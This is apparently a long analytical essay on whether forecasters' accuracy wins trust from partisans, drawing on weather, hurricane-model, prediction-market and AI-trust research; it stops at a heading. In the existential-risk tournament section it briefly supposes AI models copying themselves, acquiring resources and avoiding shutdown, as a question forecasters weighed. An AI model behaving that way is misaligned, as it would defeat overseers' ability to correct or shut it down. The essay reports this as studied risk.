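Both parties may trust the weather service for several reasons. People soon find out whether a forecast was right, and they can get caught in the rain if they ignore an accurate one. The service measures its own accuracy, and it often gives a probability, such as a 30% chance of rain, instead of a flat prediction. Tomorrow's rain also seldom favours either party. The polls can't separate these explanations, because the service has all of these advantages at once.

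The Park Service has no significant forecasting record, yet the parties agree about it even more closely than they do about the Weather Service. An agency can apparently win approval from both sides just by doing something useful that they don't fight over. Opinion of agencies at the centre of political fights is more partisan. For example, the Justice Department's rating rose 18 points among Republicans and fell 27 points among Democrats between 2024 and 2025, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican.

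The Weather Service's forecasts have become more accurate. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, notes that its three-day forecasts of the high temperature were off by an average of 6°F in 1972, and that the error had since fallen to about 3°F. The service's National Hurricane Center also reduced the average error in its three-day forecasts of where a hurricane would make landfall, from about 350 miles in the mid-1980s to about 100 miles by the time LeClerc wrote.

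Few people are likely to have seen such figures, though, so published verification is probably not what earns the public's trust. Tornado warnings show how little the public knows about the record. The service measures them with the false-alarm ratio,

false alarms / (false alarms + hits),

where a hit is a warning that a tornado did follow. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, give a ratio of 74% for a recent five-year period. They point out that the service did not actively tell the public these ratios, and that nobody notified people when a warning turned out to be false. When they surveyed households, the actual ratio in a county did not predict how many false alarms residents thought there had been.

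*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) likewise found no correlation between perceived and actual false alarm ratios for tornado warnings in the southeastern United States. People there thought the warnings were more accurate than they are. Some of the trust in these warnings may therefore depend on people not knowing the record. People get much more practice judging everyday forecasts of rain and temperature, so their impressions of those may be closer to the truth.

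### Do errors cost trust?

*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports a large regional survey in which people who saw the tornado warning system as inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less. People with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter after a hypothetical warning. When the researchers matched the answers to the service's archives, they found that people's impressions of its accuracy depended partly on the false alarms and missed tornadoes they had experienced, and partly on their knowledge and demographics.

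The effect of actual false alarms on behaviour is less clear. Trainor and colleagues found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio predicted how people responded to a warning, even though it didn't predict how common they thought false alarms were. Lim and colleagues found no such effect on behaviour. Casualty records suggest that false alarms do matter. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that a one-standard-deviation rise in an area's false-alarm ratio is associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths when a tornado comes. Areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways, so experiments give clearer evidence of cause.

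LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked students to decide on 60 nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000. It therefore paid to salt whenever

probability of freezing × $5,000 > $1,000,

which means whenever the probability was above 20%. A computer program recommended salting above a threshold of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Half the students who got this advice also saw the probability of freezing. The table gives trust ratings from 1 to 6 for the 354 students in LeClerc's analysis, apart from a control group that received no advice. The missed freezes and the costs follow from LeClerc's counts.

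| Threshold for advising salt | False alarms | Freezes missed (of 18) | Cost of following the advice | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

The best advice was a false alarm 64% of the time, because an unnecessary load of salt is much cheaper than an icy road. For the same reason, a false-alarm ratio of 74% doesn't prove that tornado warnings are bad. But students tended to trust the program more when it gave fewer false alarms, even though the version that gave the fewest also missed 11 of the 18 freezes and was the most expensive to follow. An AI adviser that warned people about unlikely disasters could likewise lose trust while giving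 excellent advice.

Stating the probability worked better than cutting false alarms. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly affect trust, how often students followed the advice, or the quality of their decisions. Adding the probability improved all three, although average trust rose only from 2.49 to 2.74, which is still in the distrustful half of the scale.

Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, used forecasts from a real snowstorm. In 130 trials, 398 students saw one forecast from two days before the snow and another from one day before. They then advised a school whether to close and learned how much snow fell. Each extra inch of error in the later forecast raised the odds of a lower trust rating by about 15%. Those odds were about 20% lower for students who also saw the chance of six or more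 inches. On these estimates, stating the probability offset roughly 1.6 inches of error (1.15^1.6 is about 1 / 0.8).

Average trust again changed little, from 3.82 to 3.99 out of 6. Changing the forecast from one day to the next did not reduce trust, and large revisions raised it slightly, although earlier experiments had found the opposite. This is weak evidence that an AI could update its forecasts as news comes in without losing trust.

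Adding probabilities to a forecast probably helps only if they are well calibrated. In one of Burgeno and Joslyn's earlier experiments, the event happened half the time whatever the forecast said, and adding probabilities brought no benefit, so they later took care to use well-calibrated ones. The way a forecaster expresses the probabilities also matters. In *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*, Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues gave 489 students seven successive updates about each of 40 storms. Students trusted the forecasts most when they included a percentage chance of a tornado, and least when they showed the chance as a colour.

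These experiments all took place at one university, and no participant had a political reason to doubt the forecasts. Burgeno and Joslyn say they measured "calculative" trust, which comes from things like past performance. They distinguish it from "relational" trust, which depends on what people think of a source's intentions and goals. A better record should increase calculative trust. But a partisan who thinks a source has an agenda distrusts its intentions, and none of these experiments tested whether accuracy reduces that distrust.

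### How hurricane forecasters came to rely on AI

Hurricane forecasters, unlike the public, study the record closely, and because of it they came to rely on AI models within about a year. The National Hurricane Center began using such models in late June 2025, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP. In the 2025 Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' tracks more accurately than any other major model, and the centre's official forecast came second, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025's huge hurricanes* quotes a review in which the centre found that DeepMind's model had also beaten the official forecast in the eastern Pacific at two to five days ahead. In 2026 the centre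 added the model to some of its consensus aids, which combine several models into one forecast.

The model did well again in 2026. The meteorologist Michael Lowry reports in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that through September 6 its track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30% five days ahead. Its forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate as the centre's. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a paper in Nature showing that the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

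Forecasters rely on DeepMind's model without understanding how it reaches its answers, according to both Lowry and Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). McNoldy admits that this makes meteorologists "a little uncomfortable". When Hurricane Isaias approached in October, conventional models at first predicted that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, and it did. Forecasters are in much the same position as Goldman's novice, who infers from a series of correct predictions that the person making them has a way of knowing.

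The forecasters are careful about how far they extend this trust. DeepMind's model predicted the strength of Isaias less accurately than the centre's blend of models did. A better reason for caution is Lowry's account of another AI model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. In 2025 it was about as good as DeepMind's at predicting where storms would go, but its forecasts of their strength were worse than a simple average of past storms. Anyone who had trusted its strength forecasts because of its record on tracks would have made a serious mistake, even though both forecasts were for the same storm. The developers have since added a correction, which cut the error to a third of its previous size in backtests.

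Human forecasters also still decide what the public hears. An individual model's forecast can change drastically every six hours, which is a problem for a county deciding whether to evacuate. As Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error, but its forecasts kept shifting. A former branch chief at the centre thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

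Little of this applies to the two voters. Hurricane forecasters score every model against the same storms, lose credibility if they pick a bad one, and have no partisan reason to prefer one storm track over another. They can also give a new model a small weight in a combined forecast and increase it if the model proves accurate. None of this is true of most voters when an AI tells them something about tariffs.

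### When a hurricane warning became political

People may be less likely to evacuate when they suspect a forecaster's motives, as Hurricane Irma illustrates. On September 5, 2017, five days before the storm hit Florida, the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh told listeners that hurricane warnings served to create panic and advance a climate change agenda. *Political Storms* (Long, Chen and Rohla, 2020) found that 34% of likely Trump voters in Florida evacuated, compared with 45% of likely Clinton voters.

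UCLA Anderson Review's *Amid Unfounded ‘Hurricane Skepticism,’ Trump Voters Were Less Likely to Evacuate* describes how researchers measured evacuation using anonymous location data from 2.7 million smartphones in Florida and coastal Texas. They inferred each owner's home from where the phone was at night, and estimated the owner's politics from the precinct's 2016 vote. They counted people as evacuees if they spent more than 24 hours at least 100 metres from home around the time of the alert.

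The gap hardly changed when Long and colleagues compared people who lived within 150 metres of each other, or when they accounted for demographic differences. So Trump voters probably didn't stay just because they lived further from the coast or had less money. The timing also points to the broadcast and the news coverage of it. The two groups had evacuated at about the same rate in the two days before, and there was no such gap in earlier hurricanes. The gap in overall evacuations peaked at the same time as Google searches for "Rush Limbaugh hurricane".

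The data can't show who heard Limbaugh or what any individual believed, and the researchers only estimated how people had voted. But this is still good evidence that politics can weaken trust in a forecaster very quickly. The Hurricane Center's record was the same on September 6 as on September 4. The split appeared even though people were deciding whether to stay in the path of one of the strongest Atlantic hurricanes on record, and Limbaugh himself hinted two days after the broadcast that he would leave.

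Some trust in the forecasts remained after the broadcast, though. About a third of likely Trump voters still evacuated, and the partisan gap in evacuation was 11 points, far smaller than the party gaps over immigration agencies. The broadcast doesn't seem to have done lasting harm to the Weather Service's reputation among Republicans, since 75% of them viewed it favourably eight years later.

Since 2025 the Trump administration has cut the staff and budgets of the service and its parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). After floods in Texas killed more than 100 people in July 2025, the service and local officials disagreed about who was to blame for people not knowing how severe the flooding would be. AP warned that this could undermine trust, but in Pew's survey a month later, 76% of adults still viewed the service favourably. The argument was mainly about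 whether warnings had reached people in time, so neither party had an obvious reason to think that the forecasters were working for the other.

Climate research has fared worse than forecasting. Smith reports that the administration fired hundreds of scientists working on the National Climate Assessment, a report that Congress requires, and shut down NOAA's database of disasters that cost more than $1 billion. In December 2025 it dismantled the National Center for Atmospheric Research, which studied both weather and climate.

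### From tomorrow's weather to the climate

Climate change is a natural test of whether trust in weather forecasts extends to a contested claim, because both subjects concern the atmosphere and NOAA works on both. The parties are much further apart on climate. In AP-NORC's June 2025 poll, about 80% of Democrats and two-thirds of Republicans wanted the federal government to play a major role in tracking the weather and warning people about it. About 80% of Democrats also wanted it to play a major role in fighting climate change to keep extreme weather from getting worse, but only about 30% of Republicans did.

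People could accept climate science and still oppose government action, so it is better to ask what they believe. According to EPIC, the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, a majority of Democrats and about a third of Republicans believe that humans are driving climate change. If 75% of Republicans view the Weather Service favourably and 33% hold this belief, then at least

75% − 33% = 42%

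of Republicans must like the service without holding it. The figures come from separate surveys, so this is only approximate, but a favourable view of the forecasters is clearly not enough to produce belief in climate science.

This comparison doesn't rule out an effect of trust in forecasts, because even fewer Republicans might accept that humans are changing the climate if the Weather Service didn't have a good reputation. A correlation between trusting forecasters and accepting climate science wouldn't prove much either, since education or a general trust in institutions could explain both. Many people may also see the local forecaster and the climate scientist as different sources. An AI would answer questions about both weather and climate, which might help trust carry over or might make people who heard its views on climate doubt its weather forecasts.

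Weather forecasts are unlikely to explain the change in Republican opinion on climate, because younger and older Republicans have presumably seen much the same forecasts, yet their views have diverged. In 2017, 26% of both groups believed in human-driven climate change. In EPIC's later poll, 42% of Republicans under 45 did, compared with 29% of those over 45.

Living through a disaster can also temporarily change people's minds about climate change. *In the Eye of the Storm* describes a survey that was already under way when Hurricane Ian struck in autumn 2022. Exposure to the hurricane increased belief in human-caused climate change across party lines, but the effect faded within six months. The tariff polls suggested that partisans agree more about what they have seen for themselves, and this result fits that pattern. However, the storm itself changed people's minds here, not a forecaster's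 success in predicting it.

LeClerc tested whether stating uncertainty, which helps weather forecasts, would also help climate projections. In the larger of two experiments, 806 people recruited online read that scientists expected the world in 2050 to be 3°F warmer, and the sea six inches higher, than the 20th-century average. Half of them also saw a 90% probability range for each figure. This group trusted the temperature projection slightly more (3.66 versus 3.47 out of 6), and the difference for the sea-level projection was similar. But their own estimates of warming and sea-level rise were no higher than the other group's. Only 17% of respondents were Republicans, so the experiment is weak evidence about the people who most need persuading.

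## Have forecasting tournaments and prediction markets won trust by being accurate?

Political and economic forecasts are much closer to the tariff dispute than weather forecasts are. Researchers have scored political and economic forecasters since the 1980s, and prediction markets now publish odds on elections. Accuracy has won these sources some users in government but little public trust. In an April 2026 survey, 56% of American voters said they did not trust prediction markets to predict events accurately, and doubts about the platforms' ability to stop cheating were about equally common in both parties.

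### From anonymous experts to superforecasters

In Philip Tetlock's first studies, a few hundred experts made checkable predictions, such as whether Italy's government debt would be between 70% and 90% of GDP in December 1998 (Harford, 2018, *Why good forecasters become better people*). But Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity, so the public couldn't look up a particular pundit's track record.

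Experts also had excuses for their failed predictions. Two common ones, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), were that the event had almost happened and that it would happen eventually. An economist who wrongly predicted that tariffs would cause a recession could use either. Outside a study, the economist would seldom need an excuse, because pundits tend to say that something "might happen", which could mean a 10% chance or a 90% chance.

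From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, paid five university groups to forecast events such as naval clashes in the South China Sea, and the group with the best Brier score won. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won in all four years. The researchers recruited volunteers from all over the world, gave more weight to those with better track records, and then pushed the combined forecast away from 50%, as Bridgewater's AI system now does. Each year they put the most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters.

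The project was large enough to separate skill from luck. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) finds that people with accurate records tend to stay accurate, and a novice who relies on a record needs this to be true. Researchers still disagree about what made the forecasters good, though someone who only wants to know whom to believe doesn't need to settle that. Mellers and colleagues credit training and teamwork as well as talent, while *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalyses the data and questions whether training and teams improved people's ability.

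### What governments did with the forecasts

By 2010, before the public tournament began, US intelligence staff with access to top-secret information could bet against one another in classified prediction markets, according to *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*. After the tournament, Tetlock and Mellers founded Good Judgment. An adviser to the company says in Penn Gazette's *Getting It Righter* that it was forecasting COVID cases a year ahead when most other forecasters looked only a week or so ahead.

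Policymakers have been slower to act on such forecasts than the tournament results might suggest. In 80,000 Hours' *What superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Ezra Karger, an economist who works with the Forecasting Research Institute, says that governments use forecasts all the time, but mostly ones whose construction they understand. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, for example, uses an index of retail sales that Karger helps to produce, and its staff can say exactly which data go into it. He calls a probability from a group of strangers online a "black box number" and says policymakers find it much easier to rely on analysts who can explain the important mechanisms. The tournaments scored accuracy but not the quality of explanations.

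This is a problem for anyone hoping that a track record can replace an explanation. Hurricane forecasters rely on a model they can't explain, but they see it tested on the same kind of question again and again. A minister deciding on a tariff faces a question that may come up only once, and presumably has to defend the decision to people who don't know what a Brier score is. AI forecasters can at least write out their reasoning, as FutureSearch did with its 212 sources. But a polished explanation is weak evidence of expertise, for the reasons Goldman gave, so the AI might persuade policymakers with its explanation, which deserves less trust than its forecast.

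### Does forecasting make people more moderate?

Tetlock also hoped that tournaments would bring political opponents closer together. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) proposed using them to replace vague predictions with numbers. In a 2019 paper, Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes tested whether tournaments bring opponents closer. In the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), they criticize people for talking as if Donald Trump must either start a ruinous trade war or rescue American factory workers. A forecaster has to say how likely each outcome is and then find out what happened.

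The researchers recruited people for a two-year tournament on US domestic events and randomly assigned some of them to a control group that made no forecasts. One question was whether Trump would announce within his first 100 days that the United States was leaving the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. According to Good Judgment's summary of the results, active forecasters had less polarized policy preferences than non-forecasters, described their own politics as more moderate, and thought people on the other side were more moderate too.

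Neither Good Judgment's summary nor Harford's account gives the size of these effects, so they could be too small to matter in an argument about tariffs. The phrase "actively engaged" in the summary may also mean that the comparison left out people who were assigned to forecast and then gave up. If so, the remaining forecasters may have been more open-minded to begin with. Random assignment prevents this bias only if the researchers include everyone they assigned in the comparison.

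Even if the effect is large, it comes from making forecasts, not from reading them. Harford suggests that forecasters become more moderate because they notice gaps in their knowledge and have to imagine how they could be wrong. Earlier research found something similar among people asked to explain how the Affordable Care Act, a US health-care law, works. Someone who asks an AI for the probability of a recession does none of this. In the 2026 column on AI forecasting, Harford compares getting a forecast from an AI to having a language model write your essay. The essay may be excellent, but you miss the experience of thinking the subject through.

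There is a little evidence on how reading other people's reasoning affects forecasters. *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments* (Chen, 2023), an undergraduate thesis supervised by Tetlock, used data from 518 people who predicted figures such as the US poverty rate and then read forecasts and reasons that seemed to come from five teammates. A randomly chosen half saw reasons that resembled one another, and the rest saw diverse ones. Those who saw diverse reasons felt less warmly towards conservatives than the others did, and their forecasts were no more accurate. "Diverse" meant that the reasons covered different topics, such as COVID or population growth, not that they came from different parties. So the thesis doesn't show that hearing from opponents backfires, but it also doesn't support the idea that reading a wider range of forecasts makes people friendlier.

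### Superforecasters and specialists argue about extinction

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought superforecasters together with specialists in nuclear war, pandemics, AI and other dangers. If a good forecasting record can persuade people, one might expect it to persuade specialists who spend months arguing with the people who have it. The 169 participants went through four stages, which Rose Hadshar and the institute describe. The institute rewarded them for explaining, persuading and updating as well as for forecasting.

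*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that the specialists and the superforecasters barely moved towards each other. The specialists put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 20% and 9%.

The specialists had a good reason not to defer to the superforecasters, who had earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years. Nobody has a record on human extinction. Levy expected opponents to make this kind of objection. The superforecasters didn't defer to the specialists' knowledge of the subject either. This wasn't a clean test of whether track records persuade people, because there was no comparison group of specialists who couldn't see the superforecasters' records.

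In 2023 the institute tried again, this time only about AI, with 22 people who disagreed much more sharply. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, gave a 0.1% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the 11 concerned participants gave 25%. The two groups hardly converged after spending perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project, although Karger thinks they understood each other's arguments by the end.

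The institute also asked them which events before 2030 would change their minds. Learning whether even the most informative of these events had happened was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. This suggests that the disagreement did not come mainly from different expectations about the next few years, which verifiable forecasts could have settled.

One of the questions shows why. It asked whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that this would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, a consistent sceptic's estimate should fall to

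(0.1% − 0.01 × 1%) / 0.99 ≈ 0.09%.

So the sceptics expected, with 99% confidence, to move by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. For a broader set of disasters caused by AI over the next thousand years, sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about timing. The evidence also supported Karger's more general explanation, that the groups disagree about how fragile the world is and how well institutions respond to threats.

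The two voters might have the same trouble, since they could agree about next year's inflation and still disagree about the tariff. A record on questions where the two sides expect different outcomes would help them more, but judging by the AI project, such questions can be hard to find even when both sides look for them.

### How accurate are prediction markets?

A typical prediction-market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 62 cents suggests a probability of about 62%. The price is only an approximate guide to the probability. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) analyses 353 million trades and finds that contracts at the same price pay out more or less often depending on the subject, the time left and the amount of trading.

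Prediction markets gained much of their reputation from the 2024 presidential election, when they favoured Trump while the leading poll-based models showed the race about even. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) calculated daily Brier scores (lower is better) for the last month of the campaign.

| Forecaster | Presidency | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
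|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |

Crane and Strumpf conclude that Kalshi, which supplied some of their data, beat the models "decisively". The first column is weaker evidence than it looks, because it describes a single event. Polymarket's average price gave Trump a 59.5% chance, which scores about 0.16 because he won. If Kamala Harris had won, it would have scored 0.35, much worse than the models. Suppose you initially thought the market and an even-odds model were equally likely to have the right probability. Trump's victory was 0.595 / 0.5 = 1.19 times as likely if the market was right as if the model was, so it should have raised your confidence in the market only from 50% to about 54%.

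The seven battleground states count for less than seven separate tests, because states tend to swing together and Trump won them all. In the Senate races, Kalshi and FiveThirtyEight were almost equally accurate. FiveThirtyEight's model was clearly more accurate in the House districts, although Kalshi's contracts there were only six days old and attracted just $236,000 in total. These results show that markets are good forecasters, but not that they are much better than good models.

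The midterms of November 2026 support the same conclusion. The markets correctly predicted that Democrats would take both the House and the Senate, though Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) notes that they missed Democrat Annie Andrews's win in South Carolina. Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, found that the markets mostly did better than late polls at naming the winners of key races. But polls measure current opinion, so a fairer comparison is with models that turn polls into probabilities. The New York Times made that comparison and found that markets did no better than the models for most of the race, according to Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). The markets did better near election day, when the models and polls were out of date.

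A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Polymarket's election forecasts were about 98% accurate. That figure means little unless we know what counted as accurate and how many of the forecasts were for safe seats.

Markets also had some embarrassing failures in 2026. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that candidates with odds as high as 90% lost in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin. The polls were also wrong in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor. A strategist who worked for the winner told NPR that the markets were "just reacting belatedly to public information" (Michigan Public, *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*).

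Three upsets don't show that the markets are badly calibrated, because one in ten favourites with a 90% chance should lose. Judging the markets also requires counting the favourites who won, and these rarely make the news. The press tends to judge markets one election at a time. According to Political Wire's *Prediction Markets’ Credibility ‘On the Line’ in Midterms* (2026), Politico presented the midterms as a test of whether the markets' skill would hold up. The Journal's story about the failures appeared by October 31, and on November 4 Reuters reported that the markets had got the big picture right. Anyone who follows the record through headlines would have lost and regained confidence in the markets within a week, without a good reason for either change.

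### Do the traders' politics bias the price?

Before the 2024 election, several critics attributed the markets' confidence in Trump to their users. Nate Silver, who was advising Polymarket at the time, wrote that its cryptocurrency-minded users had come to favor Trump more. The economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that a trader was probably manipulating the price, but withdrew the suggestion two weeks later when the trader's identity and motive came out.

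Kalshi's traders were unlike the electorate, since 86% were men and half were under 30. But Crane and Strumpf found that most of the money came from Democratic areas, but 60% of it went on Republican positions. People who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Harris. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and which side they bet on was unrelated to how their home areas voted. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers had to infer each trader's politics from a postcode, but it suggests that the people who set the price were mostly trying to make money.

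Partisanship matters more when people can't bet much. PredictIt, a smaller market, limits each trader to $850 per contract. In 2016, registered Democrats there put 36% of their shares on Trump, and registered Republicans put 58%. Experts with no money at stake can have the same bias. Crane and Strumpf cite a study in which Republican economists predicted higher growth when a Republican was president, and were less accurate. Another study they cite found that Kalshi's prices predicted inflation and unemployment figures at least as well as a survey of forecasters did. So a market's inflation forecast may be less partisan than an economist's, whether or not the two voters believe it.

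### What the public thinks

Most Americans know too little about prediction markets to have judged them on their record. FiftyPlusOne's *How Americans feel about prediction markets* describes an Ipsos poll from early 2026 in which 21% said they were at least somewhat familiar with prediction markets and 42% had never heard of them. When the pollsters asked what the contracts most resembled, 61% said gambling and 8% said investing.

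Scripps News' *Most Americans doubt prediction markets can stop insider trading* reports a survey of 2,000 registered voters in April 2026. Although 56% didn't trust the markets to predict accurately, 67% of Generation Z and 57% of Millennials did. Younger people also use the markets more. They may have come to trust the markets by watching them succeed, or they may use the markets because they already trusted them. We can't tell which from the poll.

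In the survey, 75% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats said they didn't trust the platforms to stop bad actors. So both parties can rate a forecaster equally because both distrust it. They may differ more in how much they trust the markets' accuracy, but Scripps News doesn't report those answers by party. The survey also came before the midterms, and Republicans may think less of the markets after a Democratic victory, or more of them for having predicted it.

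### Insiders, fake polls and unsettled questions

Insider trading can make a market more accurate but less trusted. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes how, in the hours before Iran's strike on Israel in October 2024, six new Polymarket accounts bought contracts for as little as ten cents and made about $1.2 million. Purchases like these push the price towards the correct outcome, which improves the market's Brier score, but ordinary traders lose money to people with secret information. In April 2026, US prosecutors brought the first federal charges for insider trading on a prediction market. They accused a soldier of making about $410,000 by using classified information about the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

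Nobody knows how common this is. *ForesightFlow* (2026) cites an estimate that traders made $143 million in suspicious profits on Polymarket over two years. The estimate comes from a statistical search for unusual trades, some of which may have been lucky or well researched.

Some traders can go further and make their own predictions come true. According to Michigan Public, the traders that market operators caught in 2026 included a former congressman who had bet that he would not attend the State of the Union address. His accurate forecast was no evidence that he understood politics. Harford raises a similar worry about AI forecasters, which belong to some of the world's most powerful companies. He quotes the writer Carissa Véliz's warning that the surest way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there. Such a company might need to show that it had not helped cause the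 events its AI predicted.

People also suspect manipulation when there may not have been any. In August 2026, a 21-year-old published invented polls under the name Median Strategies, including one favouring Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, which she shared on social media. News organisations reported the polls as real. When the hoax came to light, many people immediately assumed it was a scheme to move the prediction markets. Its creator called it a social experiment. People with knowledge of the matter told NPR that Kalshi had found no bets by him on those races and that he didn't seem to have a Polymarket account.

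Kalshi presents the episode as a success because, it says, its prices barely reacted to the fake polls. The company also says that when a trader spent more than $1 million on one candidate for mayor, the odds moved for only nine seconds. But Amanda Fischer of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial reform, says the markets are "very easily manipulated". How easily a market can be manipulated probably depends on how much other money is in it. Kalshi's House contracts in 2024 attracted less than $10,000 per district on average, so a manipulator could have moved those prices for much less.

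An election doesn't always settle who will lead the government. Three days after Israelis voted in 2026, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket still disagreed about who the next prime minister would be, which in Israel depends on coalition talks as well as votes.

Researchers seem not to have studied how partisans react when a market's odds are against their own side. Crane and Strumpf's data show how partisans bet, but most voters never bet, and those who do have a financial reason to set their loyalties aside. One small hopeful sign from the midterms is *As polls faltered, prediction markets knew a blue wave was coming* (Laidlaw, 2026), an article in the conservative outlet Blaze Media that credits the markets with predicting the Republicans' defeat. But it appeared almost two weeks after the election, when Republicans could believe the markets without accepting any new bad news.

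## Do partisans respond to an AI differently from a human source?

Partisans seem to treat an AI much as they treat a human adviser. They usually shift their views towards its advice once they hear it, but they shift less if they think it favours the other party. When they can choose an AI, many prefer one from their own side. Scott Alexander hoped that a machine might partly escape the suspicion of bias that human forecasters face. In surveys, Republicans and Democrats trust chatbots' answers about equally, which gives this hope some support, but few people in either party trust them much.

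### Trust in AI by party

Polls have found small party gaps in trust in AI's answers, and larger gaps in views of the companies that make AI and the government's ability to regulate it. *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,954 Americans. About one in ten people in each party trusted chatbots for political information at least most of the time, while more than half of Democrats and about a quarter of Republicans trusted traditional media that much. *Most Americans don't trust AI for news* (The Center Square, 2026) and *Views on AI in elections* (Verasight, 2026) also found only small party gaps. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found larger ones when Pew asked 5,119 adults about companies and regulation in February.

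| Question | Republicans | Democrats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI for accurate, unbiased political information | 39% | 34% | The Center Square |
| Not comfortable with a chatbot's help in choosing a candidate | 59% | 63% | Verasight |
| Not confident that US companies will develop AI responsibly | 53% | 65% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Not confident that the government will regulate AI effectively | 61% | 74% | Gottfried and colleagues |

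The gaps over companies and regulation are recent. In 2024 the parties did not differ meaningfully about the companies, and Republicans were more doubtful about regulation than Democrats (70% to about 54%). Democrats became the more doubtful party after the presidency changed hands.

Partisan opinion of a single company can also shift quickly. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026. The gap was only one point for Anthropic, which had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift limits on surveillance and weapons uses. These differences have little to do with how accurate the companies' models are, so an AI adviser could lose one party's goodwill even if its forecasts stayed just as accurate.

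Americans distrust information from AI less than they did in 2024, but few trust it strongly. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 adults in July and August, 49% had little or no confidence that information from AI was reliable, down from 64% in 2024. But only 7% put a lot of trust in chatbots for information about the government, the lowest share for any of 15 sources. In the same survey, 9% said they would be very likely to accept something as fact if an AI had verified it, compared with 60% if it was based on data. A published track record is data, so it might persuade people more than an AI's assurance that it is right.

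An AI's predictions also need to be checked against data that both sides accept, and AP-NORC found a much larger partisan swing in trust in federal information. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with at least moderate trust in federal agencies' information about the government fell from 72% to 41%, while the share of Republicans rose from 26% to 49%. Only 18% of all adults put a lot of trust in federal information about inflation, down from 26%, so even an AI that predicted the price index perfectly could face voters who doubt the index.

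### Warning people that the AI is biased

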